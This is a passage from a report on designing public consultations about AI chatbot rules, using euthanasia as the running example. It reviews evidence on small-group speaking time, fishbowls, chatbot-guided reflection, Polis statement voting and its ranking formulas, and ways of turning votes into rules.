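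The best evidence for the platform is about changes in opinion, not speaking time. In a randomized trial in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met with a human moderator, in person or by video, or used the platform without one. Results from a trial in Nepal were mostly similar. Groups could show the same change of opinion even if they divided speaking time differently, so these trials do not show that the queue equalizes speaking time.

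The developers' usage figures show how little speaking time participants share. At the Meta forum, rooms were open for a total of 328 hours for 1,602 people, which is about 12 minutes each over the whole weekend if divided equally, before subtracting instructions and silences. (The published results count fewer people because they exclude those who did not complete both surveys.) The average participant spent only about two of the 3.8 scheduled hours in the rooms.

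These totals do not show how evenly participants divided the time. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone) examines whether people who were harder to recruit spoke, interrupted and voted differently at the forum. A company should want to know this about its own events, because recruiting people who distrust AI adds little to the discussion if they don't speak.

### Group size and seating

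In the health trial, people in larger groups had smaller shares of the talk because more people shared the time. In the two-hour sessions and the panels, speaking time was also more unequal in larger groups, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The Gini did not rise with group size in the in-person part of the two-meeting format or in the online poll, where groups had between 5 and 13 members.

Smaller groups give each person more time to speak but fewer people to learn from. A group of five is less likely than a group of ten to include someone who has cared for a dying parent. Small groups can still be unequal, since the large gaps in the redistribution experiment appeared in groups of five.

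Organizers can also seat people so that fewer of them are outnumbered. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend requiring unanimity where women are few and using majority rule where they are a large majority. This advice is hard to apply to a whole panel. Suppose 80 people, half of them women, sit at 16 tables of five. If organizers put four women at each of ten tables, the other six tables will have only men. If they instead put two or three women at every table, the experiment suggests that women will speak somewhat less than men under either rule, with a slightly smaller gap under unanimity.

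Women in the experiment spoke longest in all-female groups, which is some reason to let terminally ill participants meet separately first. But the experiment was about gender, and all its participants were white. The result may not apply to patients, whom others might treat as experts on the question rather than as people of lower status.

### Aliases in text chat

If people discount an argument because a woman made it, organizers could hide who is speaking. In a text chat where people use aliases such as "Participant 4", nobody sees a face or hears an accent, and several people can type at once. Friess and Eilders (2015), whose review the Stanford developers cite, concluded that identifying participants makes online discussion more rational and civil but may reduce participation and inclusion, so aliases would have the opposite effects.

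Among people who posted on the health trial's text forum, women contributed significantly less than men in person but not online. However, the correlations between being a woman and contributing were close (−0.14 in person and −0.08 online), so the difference may be due to chance. White and better-educated participants wrote more than others on the forum, and the people who posted divided their words less equally online than in person (a Gini coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.35). This is indirect evidence that text can make a discussion less equal overall, even if it helps women.

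An alias also hides things the group might want to know. A hospice nurse's account is persuasive partly because listeners can tell she is speaking from experience. Under an alias, she would have to state her profession, and the other participants would have to take her word for it.

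## Fishbowls, expert panels and private reflection: changing one's mind without speaking

Even if ten people at a table share the speaking time equally, each of them listens for nine-tenths of the discussion. In a fishbowl, or in front of a panel of experts, some people may never speak. If listeners change their minds about as much as speakers do, a company has to plan what participants will hear as carefully as it plans who will talk.

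### How a fishbowl works

Seeds for Change's *Fishbowl discussions*, a guide for facilitators, suggests asking for volunteers to start in the inner circle while everyone else listens. The facilitator might also give the volunteers roles, such as banana farmer or supermarket manager. *Emotional intelligence among medical students* describes a fishbowl in Chennai with 86 students, five of them in the middle. An hour shared equally among 86 people would give each of them 42 seconds. In the fishbowl, a listener who wanted to add to a speaker's point or object to it took that speaker's seat.

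In another version, the two circles swap places. Tricio, Montt and colleagues describe a course that did this in *Student experiences of two small group teaching formats*. About ten dental students discussed a clinical case for 30 minutes while another ten took notes. The listeners then had ten minutes to ask questions and make corrections before the swap.

Seeds for Change recommends fishbowls because participants can choose how involved to get. Tricio and colleagues cite teaching guides that recommend the format for bringing out divergent views and improving relations between groups. These recommendations give reasons to try fishbowls but don't show that the format works.

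Very few studies compare a fishbowl with anything else. *Digital teaching tools in sports medicine* (Hertling, Hertling and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial that assigned 144 German medical students to an online seminar or an online fishbowl. The fishbowl students scored 81.4% on quizzes, compared with 78.1% in the seminar. Students also talked for 48 minutes of each 90-minute class in the fishbowl, compared with 36 minutes in the seminar. But the fishbowl students had received a training workshop and 20 questions to prepare for each case, which could explain both results.

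Tricio and colleagues taught the same 159 students by seminar in one semester and by fishbowl in the next. Average quiz scores rose from 64% to 78% among third-year students, but only from 71% to 74% among fifth-year students, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The students had also studied for longer by the second semester, which may explain some of the improvement. Neither study measured opinions, so neither shows how a fishbowl would affect people's views on chatbots and euthanasia.

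### Participants who said nothing

Ordinary small groups provide closer evidence on listeners. Goyal and colleagues analyzed transcripts from a 2021 event in which 617 people, recruited with 38 American colleges and universities, discussed eight proposals on elections, climate and the economy. The participants met in 116 online groups on Stanford's platform. An AI model scored each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2).

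The researchers then ran a regression, a method that estimates how closely two quantities move together while holding others constant. Each of the 460 data points was one group discussing one proposal:

change in the group's average rating = b × average support voiced + adjustments

Participants gave their ratings in private surveys, on a scale from 0 to 10. The analysis adjusted for the group's starting average, the number of statements, how novel and well justified they were, and which proposal the group was discussing. The estimate for b was 1.60. On average, 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, and b was 1.19 when the researchers measured change only among these members.

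Suppose two groups start with the same average, but the statements average 1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The regression predicts that the second group will finish 0.8 points higher, and its silent members 0.6 points higher. The estimate for silent members has a standard error of 0.24, so they may have moved as much as everyone else.

None of this shows that the discussion caused the change. The event had no control group, and nobody randomly assigned groups to hear more or less support. Someone already persuaded by the briefing would speak in favor and give a higher rating afterwards, even if nobody in the group influenced anyone else.

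Looking only at silent members mostly removes that problem, because they made none of the statements. But people choose when to stay silent. In a group that mostly favors a proposal, someone who has come to support it may feel others have already made the point, while someone who still objects speaks up. The silent members would then appear to have followed the group even if they had decided beforehand. An experimenter could rule this out by randomly assigning listeners to hear recordings of different discussions.

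The link between voiced support and opinion change was stronger when statements were better justified, while novel arguments had no detectable advantage. Goyal and colleagues take the stronger link as a sign that people respond to good reasoning. But the AI model scored justification by whether a speaker gave "examples or anecdotes", so the result could equally mean that people respond to stories. A hospice nurse describing two patients might sway more listeners than someone explaining a principle, even if those patients weren't typical.

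### Who sits in the inner circle

If listeners do follow the support they hear, the choice of speakers matters more in a fishbowl than at separate tables. Suppose 60 people discuss whether a chatbot should give its own view on euthanasia, and 12 of them oppose the idea. If organizers fill five inner seats at random, the chance that no opponent starts in the middle is nearly one in three. Without an opponent there, all 60 people miss the opposing case, rather than only the ten at a single table.

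Rotating seats help only if someone who disagrees is willing to walk to the middle of the room. The devout participant who would keep quiet at a table is unlikely to come forward in front of 59 people. Asking for volunteers has the same weakness, because it favors the confident. Organizers could instead survey everyone privately, draw the first speakers by lot from each side, and keep a chair free for anyone with a view that no one has voiced yet.

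Organizers also can't tell from a single fishbowl whether the format changed people's views. All 60 people hear the same conversation, so a one-point rise in their average could be due to one eloquent speaker. Organizers would need several fishbowls with different speakers to separate the two effects.

People outside the room may respond differently again. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2011 Irish citizens' forum in which a control group received the same information packs but did not meet, and changed their opinions less than the participants did. In the US health trial, too, reading alone hardly changed attitudes. But these people read background material, not an account of what a panel had said, so the results are a poor guide to how the public would react to a company's published video or report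 of its panel.

### How a discussion opens

There is little evidence on whether the first speaker sets the direction for everyone else. In simulations by Anthis and colleagues, AI agents that spoke later had more influence, but AI agents may not respond to each other as people do.

The closest evidence from studies of people concerns how a whole group opens its discussion. For *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) gathered 122 students in Geneva to discuss whether long-term foreign residents should be able to vote and stand for office. They randomly assigned the students to 12 groups, each of which opened its discussion in one of three ways. The table shows changes in private ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a figure significantly different from zero.

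| Opening | Average size of change | Net change | Influence of the group's starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a position and justify it | 1.03* | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Introduce yourself without taking a position | 1.83* | −1.37* | 1.14* |
| Discuss values and facts, then take a position after 40 minutes | 1.20* | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The last column shows how much more a person's view shifted in the favorable direction for each point more favorable the rest of the group was at the start. People who only introduced themselves changed their minds most and followed their group most closely. They were also the only participants who did no better on a factual quiz afterwards. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform played a part.

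In Geneva, stating a position seems to have protected people from the group's influence, perhaps because they did not want to back down in public. The same reluctance could stop someone from accepting a better argument. The result complicates the warning by Luskin and colleagues that public statements of position put pressure on the undecided. With only four groups for each opening, though, a single unusual group could have shaped the results.

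The experiment did not compare earlier speakers with later ones. An AI company that runs many small groups could do this cheaply by choosing each group's first speaker at random and checking whether the group moves towards that person's starting view.

### When jurors change their minds

People may do much of their rethinking before a formal discussion begins. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury, a panel of 12 citizens who considered the future of a controversial rainforest road in Queensland, Australia. The jurors answered surveys at the start, after the information phase and at the end. Their attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads.

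*Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports how a jury ranked five options. At first, closing the road was the last choice of seven jurors and the first choice of two. By the end, it was the first choice of seven. New facts were not always the reason. One juror, who "didn't really learn much new", said that seeing the road had prompted thoughts about the area's international significance.

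However, the jurors also talked to each other during the information phase. Niemeyer and Blamey's timetable includes four hours of jury sessions before the second survey, and the jurors also conferred before questioning witnesses. The study therefore shows that much of the change came before the day set aside for deliberation and report writing, but it cannot separate the effect of private thought from that of the earlier conversations.

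Thompson and colleagues separated the stages more finely in three Scottish juries on windfarms, with 47 jurors in total. Jurors heard witnesses on one Saturday, went home for two or three weeks, and returned for a day of deliberation. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell by 3.1 points on the first day, hardly changed during the break, and fell by another 0.8 on the last day. Scores on two other scales followed a similar pattern.

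The averages could hide changes in individual jurors' views during the break. The break also involved more than reflection, because jurors received a handbook and written answers from witnesses.

In both countries the information came first, so people might have changed most at that stage because it was when they first thought seriously about the subject. According to Thompson and colleagues, Goodin and Niemeyer reject this explanation because the changes were not proportional to the time spent. Thompson and colleagues also cite Canadian citizens' assemblies that held discussions both before and after the information session, and there the information session still influenced attitudes most. This makes order a less likely explanation, though none of these studies randomly varied it.

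The same witnesses can also affect audiences differently. Support for wind power fell by 7.0 points on the first day in Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a windfarm, but by only 1.1 in Aberfeldy, which already had one nearby. Each jury had fewer than 20 members, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even so, a company that invites experts to speak about chatbots and euthanasia should not assume that terminally ill people and software engineers will draw the same conclusions. It should also let critics choose some of the speakers, because the speakers may change more opinions than the discussion does.

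### Reflecting alone or with a chatbot

People who reflect alone tend to gather reasons for what they already believe, and nobody contradicts them. *How Deliberation Happens* takes deliberation to mean reasoning together rather than individually. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's questions could make private reflection more useful.

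The researchers recruited 1,465 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot, which asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote a short statement in response to similar questions. The control group watched an unrelated video. The 1,173 people in the final sample then joined 391 groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or live facial recognition by police, anonymously and by text.

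An AI model scored the discussions on qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than controls, so about 62% of them scored above the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written statements, which did no better than controls. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

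Li and colleagues checked a sample of the scores against human judgments and compared them with a second AI model's scores. But they used the same model as both the reflection chatbot and the main judge, so it may still have given higher scores to the kind of answer that its own questions encouraged.

The chatbot affected the timing of people's shifts more clearly than their size. The shifts below are in points on a seven-point scale, regardless of direction.

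| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average shift before the discussion | Average shift over the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

By the end, people's ratings had shifted about equally far in all three conditions, and in similar directions. Those who had watched the video made more of that shift during the discussion. Since 17.4% changed their rating even after an unrelated video, more than half of the early changes after the chatbot might have happened anyway.

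Written reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, by 0.14 standard deviations, although this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. People who wrote also felt they understood the policy less well, perhaps because they had noticed gaps in their knowledge.

### Putting the steps in order

These findings suggest that participants in a consultation on AI rules should write privately, listen, talk, and then answer privately again. In the euthanasia example, they would first write down which rule they prefer and why, without showing anyone. This is mainly useful as a record of each person's reasons, in their own words, before they have heard anyone else's. Li and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that it will improve the discussion.

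Next, participants would hear experts or a fishbowl with speakers from each side, and then discuss the question in small mixed groups. A short private survey just before the discussion would show which changes had already happened. Without it, a company might credit the small groups with changes that the experts or fishbowl had produced. A control group should answer the same surveys.

A company could replace the writing with a chatbot interview, but if it used its own model, the model would be interviewing people about its own rules. Using another developer's model and publishing its instructions would reduce this conflict of interest. Participants who distrust AI should be able to choose a human interviewer, but the company would then have to check whether the two kinds of interview led to different answers.

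None of the experiments tested this whole sequence. The least certain choice is whether to write before listening, because people who have written down a view may defend it even if nobody else has read it. A company could test this by randomly assigning half its participants to listen first and half to write first, then comparing the two groups' final ratings and reasons.

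## Asynchronous online input: who writes, who votes and what rises

In asynchronous statement voting, participants never meet, so nobody has to wait for a turn or speak in front of strangers. A devout participant who would keep quiet about euthanasia in a face-to-face discussion can privately support a statement about the sanctity of life. But most participants only vote, so a minority writes the statements everyone else votes on.

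Governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used the voting tool Polis, and Anthropic used it in Collective Constitutional AI to collect rules for a language model from about 1,000 US adults. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), the largest study of how people use Polis, analyzes 6.5 million votes from 119 conversations. These conversations served purposes such as government consultations and citizens' assemblies, so the figures describe the format in general rather than AI consultations.

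### How Polis works

Organizers post a question and some starting statements, such as "A chatbot should never say whether euthanasia is right". The median conversation opened with 23 starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit a statement of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until a moderator approves it. Without strict moderation, it appears immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. About half of the conversations used strict moderation. Polis does not tell authors whether moderators accepted their statements.

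Polis then decides which statement to show each person next by a weighted lottery. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the weight as:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²

Here n is the number of votes the statement has received. Its estimated agreement rate is a, or (agree votes + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and its estimated pass rate is p, or (passes + 1) ÷ (n + 2). E is larger for statements that separate people with different voting patterns. The last term gives new statements an advantage that shrinks as votes come in. The table shows how the weight changes if E stays the same.

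| Votes so far | Weight relative to a new statement |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5 agree | 2.7 |
| 5 disagree | 0.07 |
| 5 pass | 0.002 |
| 20 agree | 0.37 |
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 0.10 |

A statement is more likely to be shown than a new one if its first five voters like it, but it is almost never shown if they all pass. People may pass because a statement is badly written, but also because it raises something they have never thought about, such as how a chatbot should talk to a patient who has refused treatment.

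The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and most of the table is usually blank. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Google's Jigsaw, describes a month-long exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which nearly 8,000 residents voted over a million times on 3,940 statements. A complete table would have had about 31 million votes, so roughly 97% of the cells were empty.

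To group the voters, Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and divides them into two to five groups. It generally leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that filling in missing votes credits people with views they never expressed, and that the grouping can put someone in a group whose typical member is far from them. Someone who opposes euthanasia but wants chatbots to be frank about it might fit badly in any group.

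The groups Polis finds also depend on the order in which votes arrived, because it starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the voters using the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but an organizer who announces that the public has split into two camps may be reporting a result of the order in which people voted.

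### The score for agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by how well they do in every group. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees:

group's rate = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' rates to get the score. Suppose 98 people in a larger group and 18 in a smaller one vote on three statements.

| Statement | Larger group's rate | Smaller group's rate | All voters who agree | Score |
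|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot should never give its own view on euthanasia | 0.90 (89 agree) | 0.20 (3 agree) | 79% | 0.18 |
| A chatbot should begin with the arguments on each side | 0.70 (69 agree) | 0.70 (13 agree) | 71% | 0.49 |
| A chatbot should mention that laws differ between countries | 0.98 (97 agree) | 0.55 (10 agree) | 92% | 0.54 |

All three would pass a majority vote, and the ban on giving a view would rank above the rule about presenting arguments, with 79% support compared with 71%. The score reverses that order because most of the smaller group opposes the ban. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring highly if its members are united against it.

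The score protects minorities by giving their votes more weight. One more vote agreeing with the rule about presenting arguments would add 0.035 to the rule's score if it came from the smaller group, but only 0.007 from the larger one. A minority gets this protection only if Polis identifies it as a group, and four terminally ill people among hundreds of voters probably won't form one.

*Community by Design* (2025) calls the score "largely ad hoc". A simple alternative, which Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, is to rank statements by their approval in the least favorable group. The rule about presenting arguments would then rank first, at 0.70, ahead of the statement about laws, at 0.55. A company choosing between these scores is deciding whether strong support in one group can make up for lukewarm support in another.

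The score can also be misleading when few people have voted. If two people in each group see a statement and all four agree, each group's rate is 3 ÷ 4 and the score is 0.56, higher than anything in the table. Organizers should set a minimum number of votes per group before comparing scores.

### What participants gain and lose by not meeting

Small and colleagues deliberately left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic. Participants also can't interrupt or talk for twenty minutes, and voters can't see or hear the author, as in a text chat with aliases.

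The drawback is that participants don't exchange reasons. The hospice nurse could write, "I nurse dying people. Many feel they are a burden, and a chatbot's opinion could tip them." That fits within 140 characters, but nobody can ask her how many patients have felt this way, or whether a neutral answer would have helped them. A voter who disagrees can only click a button or write a separate statement, which the nurse may never see.

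Small differences in wording can also determine whether a statement divides people. In a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether to allow Uber, opponents of the company tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A moderator in a live discussion might have suggested the milder wording as soon as someone objected, whereas on Polis someone has to think of it, submit it and hope that enough people see it.

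In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) studied four Polis conversations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements were not reliably more popular across the two opinion groups in any of the conversations, even though people can read what they like into a vague slogan. To measure ambiguity, the researchers had a language model play people with different outlooks and judge whether each statement permitted or ruled out particular actions. They scored a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated people disagreed.

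The finding is only correlational, and on a separate set of university speech policies the model's ambiguity scores matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48). Still, the finding gives a company no reason to prefer vague statements in the hope of finding agreement. It doesn't show what is lost by limiting the length of statements, because all the statements on Polis were short.

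Early statements also gather more votes, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, even though the lottery gives new ones an advantage. People who arrive early can't vote on later statements unless they come back, and only 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's data returned for another session. Some others may have returned on a different device, in which case Polis would have counted them as new people. If the nurse submits her statement on the last day, most of the people she wants to reach have already left.

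### Who writes and who votes

Only 15.8% of the 113,257 participants for whom Gelauff had individual data wrote a statement. The rest voted on other people's statements. Voting on first visits was also unequal.

| Participant's rank by activity | Votes in first visit | Length of first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 | 0 seconds |
| 25th percentile | 6 | 49 seconds |
| Median | 28 | 4 minutes |
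| 75th percentile | 63 | 11 minutes |
| 90th percentile | 136 | 24 minutes |

Gelauff does not report the share of votes cast by the most active people, but the published figures give bounds on it. The most active tenth cast at least 136 votes each, or at least 24% of all votes together. The less active half cast at most about 14%, not counting return visits.

These inequalities affect the result differently from unequal speaking time, because someone who votes on 136 statements still has only one vote on each. The more serious problem is the exclusion of people who cast few votes. At least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer on their first visit, and Polis left them out when it grouped the voters unless they returned or had answered everything available. In the Uber consultation, close to 2,000 people took part, but only 1,238 remained after moderators removed some statements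 and the analysts dropped people with fewer than seven votes. A company that reports 2,000 participants in such a case overstates how many people shaped its map of opinion.

### Testing the 90-9-1 rule

According to the often repeated 90-9-1 rule, 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. The best support comes from *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014), which studied forums on drinking, depression, panic and smoking with 63,990 registered members. The top 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts and the bottom 90% wrote 1.7%. However, 19.4% of members had posted at least once, about twice the share the rule implies.

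Other communities fit the rule less well. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* found that 60–70% of registered users on two British forums about respiratory illness never posted. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a Facebook group of 774 people in which most members had posted or commented, although ten people wrote 42% of the posts.

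Some studies count only people who wrote something. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) does this for Community Notes, where users of the social network X write notes on posts that may mislead. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) does the same for 260 million comments on South Korea's largest news site.

| Community | Never wrote anything | Written by the top 1% | Written by the top 10% |
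|---|---|---|---|
| Polis conversations | 84% | – | – |
| Four health forums | 81% | 74% | 98% |
| Two respiratory forums | 60–70% | – | – |
| Narcolepsy Facebook group | 40% | 42% (top 1.3%) | – |
| Community Notes | Not counted | – | 58% |
| Korean news comments | Not counted | – | 50% |

The last two rows would look more unequal if they included people who only read. In the health forums, the top 10% of members made up about half of everyone who had ever posted, so comparing them with the top 10% of Community Notes writers exaggerates the difference.

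A few people usually write a large part of the content, as the rule predicts, but its numbers are a poor forecast. It also counts everyone who doesn't write as a passive reader, but on Polis the 84% who wrote nothing still voted. That figure excludes people who opened the page and left without voting.

A company may be able to influence how evenly the writing is spread among participants. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found similar inequality across topics on the same platform. This suggests that a platform's design matters, though different platforms also attract different people. Commenting is also more unequal in larger Reddit communities, according to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), and Kim and Noh found the same for more popular news stories. If a consultation on chatbots and euthanasia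 is widely publicized, the company may hear from more people but depend more heavily on a few writers.

### Evidence on the design choices

Organizers have very little randomized evidence on any of these choices. Most of what is known about Polis comes from comparing conversations that different organizers ran for different purposes.

The starting statements probably affect how much agreement organizers find. In Gelauff's data, 29% of votes on the starting statements were disagreements, compared with 17% of votes on statements written by participants. Organizers may include divisive statements on purpose, and participants may write things they expect others to like. Two companies that consult the same public with different starting statements could therefore report different levels of consensus. A company could test this by randomly giving half its participants starting statements written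 by its staff and the other half starting statements written by its critics.

From March 2025 to July 2026, a software error made Polis choose which statement to show next with roughly equal chances instead of using its weights. Gelauff proposes comparing conversations from before and during the error, which might show whether the weights inflate agreement, but does not carry out the comparison. It would be weaker evidence than an experiment because the topics and participants also changed.

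Organizers can also choose whether participants see how others have voted. Polis can show nothing, a few popular and divisive statements with their vote shares, or the whole map of opinion. Small and colleagues warned that these displays could bias votes, and knew of no study that had measured the effect. Until one does, the cautious choice is to hide the results from participants who are still voting.

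*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment in which 510 Singaporeans spent three weeks discussing population policy on a forum with reply threads. People on the more heavily moderated versions considered each other's claims less valid and the policy less legitimate. These are opinions about the process, so the experiment does not show whether moderation changed the values people expressed.

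Polis moderators rejected about 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was lower. Many rejections may be harmless. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that, a week before the end of the Bowling Green conversation, moderators had cut about 5,500 statements to nearly 3,500, mainly because of repetition. Gelauff also compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected ones had drawn more passes but not significantly more disagreement, so there is little sign that moderators were removing views because they were unpopular. The comparison can't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted.

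Anonymity and reply threads remain largely untested in this setting. All the Singapore participants used numbers instead of names and could reply to each other, so their experiment can't show the effect of either choice. Davies and Chandler treat anonymity as a trade-off that depends on the purpose of a discussion. For AI rules, a company could keep votes anonymous but let writers state relevant experience, such as nursing, which organizers could check privately. It could also give reply threads to a random half of participants, then see whether they vote differently from the other half and whether fewer of them write.

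### Whether unequal writing matters

Defenders of the format can reply that voting needs no eloquence and that every writer has the same 140-character limit. A participant who speaks for 48 seconds at a table of eight may have little influence, but someone who never writes on Polis can still cast a vote equal to anyone else's. In the Uber consultation, only about 100 people wrote statements, yet they produced proposals that both sides supported, such as compulsory liability insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed much of this.

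The reply holds only if the statements cover the range of views, because nobody can vote for a value that nobody has written down. Suppose four participants have a terminal illness and dislike being given a crisis line number whenever they mention dying. If each has a 15.8% chance of writing a statement, the chance that none of them writes one is 0.842⁴, or about 50%. If illness or lack of confidence makes them half as likely to write, it rises to 72%. Their objection might then never come up, and people reading the results couldn't tell that it was missing.

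Organizers can reduce this risk by interviewing these people beforehand and turning their concerns into starting statements. They could also ask every participant to write one statement before seeing any others, so that who writes would depend less on confidence.

Organizers could then close the writing stage and have everyone vote on the same short list. That would remove the blanks in the table and the advantage of early statements. It also seems practical, since people typically voted on 93% of the statements in conversations that had few, compared with 15% in conversations that had many. The median first visit produced 28 votes, so a list of about 30 would be realistic for roughly half the participants. They would still need a fair way to choose the 30.

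At the end, the company could ask each person privately whether any statement had expressed their main concern. If most people say yes but most patients say no, the company should collect more statements from patients before counting the votes.

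## Turning contributions into rules: votes, consensus and AI drafting

A company may collect thousands of votes and hundreds of statements on a topic such as euthanasia, but have room for only a few sentences about it in its specification. Organizers can turn the contributions into rules by counting votes, asking the group to agree on a text, or having an AI model draft one. The same contributions can produce different rules depending on the method.

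### One set of votes, three sets of rules

Suppose 100 people vote on five candidate rules for a company's chatbot. They can approve as many as they like, but the company can adopt only three. The voters fall into three clusters. Forty mainly want the chatbot to be neutral, and 35 mainly want it to be frank. The other 25 have been seriously ill or have cared for someone who was, and they mainly want it to treat people who ask about dying as capable adults.

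| Candidate rule | Neutrality (40) | Frankness (35) | Experience of illness (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give its own view on euthanasia | 38 | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Give its own view when the user asks | 2 | 33 | 10 | 45 |
| Set out the arguments on each side | 36 | 17 | 14 | 67 |
| Mention that laws differ between countries | 30 | 26 | 18 | 74 |
| Give a crisis line number only if the user seems to be in danger | 8 | 12 | 24 | 44 |

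If the company adopts every rule that a majority approves, the chatbot will set out the arguments, mention the law and never give its own view. The company will leave out frankness and the rule about crisis lines, although 24 of the 25 people with experience of illness want the latter.

If a rule instead needs 60% support in every cluster, only the one about laws passes. Hardly anyone objects to it, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot may give an opinion, and even the largest cluster loses the rule it cares about most. At a threshold of 45%, the rule about setting out arguments would pass too. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a choice about content. (The Polis score, which multiplies the clusters' approval rates, has no such cutoff.)

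A proportional selection gives each cluster places according to its size. Here the clusters are due 1.2, 1.05 and 0.75 of the three places, so each gets one and fills it with its favorite rule. The company ends up with "never give a view", "give a view when asked" and the rule about crisis lines, and loses the two rules with the widest support. The first two rules chosen also contradict each other. A report to the company could include both, but a chatbot can't follow both. The company could use the proportional list to decide what people should discuss next, or let users choose between the two rules in their settings.

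### Algorithms for choosing statements

When there are hundreds of statements, organizers often let an algorithm select among them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several of these algorithms in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using votes from American discussions about protest in which 105 to 307 people answered each of six questions. Each participant had voted on only a few statements, and the discussion platform had estimated their other votes.

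The researchers checked how many people approved none of the selected statements, overall and within political groups. They also measured whether any selected statement had support across political groups, how well the selection covered the range of opinion, and how much the statements repeated one another.

No algorithm did best on everything. On divisive questions, picking the statements with the most approvals left about as many people unrepresented as picking at random, or more, probably because the same people tend to approve all the popular statements. Ranking statements by their approval in the political group that liked each one least worked better and, by design, found the most agreement across groups. But it usually represented fewer people than the proportional methods, and it requires organizers to know everyone's political leanings.

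The proportional methods start from a standard called justified representation. If organizers choose k statements for n people, then any group of at least n/k people who all approve some statement must include someone who approves a selected one. One popular statement can be enough to meet this standard. In the example above, n/k is 33.3, so only groups of 34 or more count, and the rule about laws passes by itself because only 26 people don't approve it. A stricter version lets each selected statement represent only an equal share of the participants, so a popular statement can't count as representing everyone who approves it.

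Hafid and colleagues added a preference for statements that different people support. When choosing two or three statements, their method usually represented the most people, with little loss of agreement compared with picking the most popular ones. However, only two of the six questions were divisive enough to be a hard test, and nobody asked participants whether they felt represented. A company could reasonably use such a method to shorten a list before a final vote, but the evidence doesn't support using it to write the rules.

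### Asking for consensus and voting by show of hands

When a group has to agree on a text, its members start looking for a wording that nobody will block rather than asking which rule is best. "Handle euthanasia sensitively", for example, is hard to object to. Anyone who holds out gains bargaining power, which may be why outnumbered women spoke more when decisions had to be unanimous in the American experiment on redistributing income. But everyone else also has to stay until that person agrees.

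A consensus requirement does not always change the outcome. In the German experiment on giving money to refugees, requiring consensus made a clear difference only in groups of like-minded, selfish people.

Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. An alternative is what political scientists call meta-consensus, in which people agree on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, but may still prefer different options. For example, two people might agree that a chatbot's opinion could sway someone who is dying and that a refusal to answer can feel dismissive, but weigh these concerns differently. A specification writer would learn more from their reasoning than from a statement they could both endorse,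 because the reasoning shows which objections the writer has to address.

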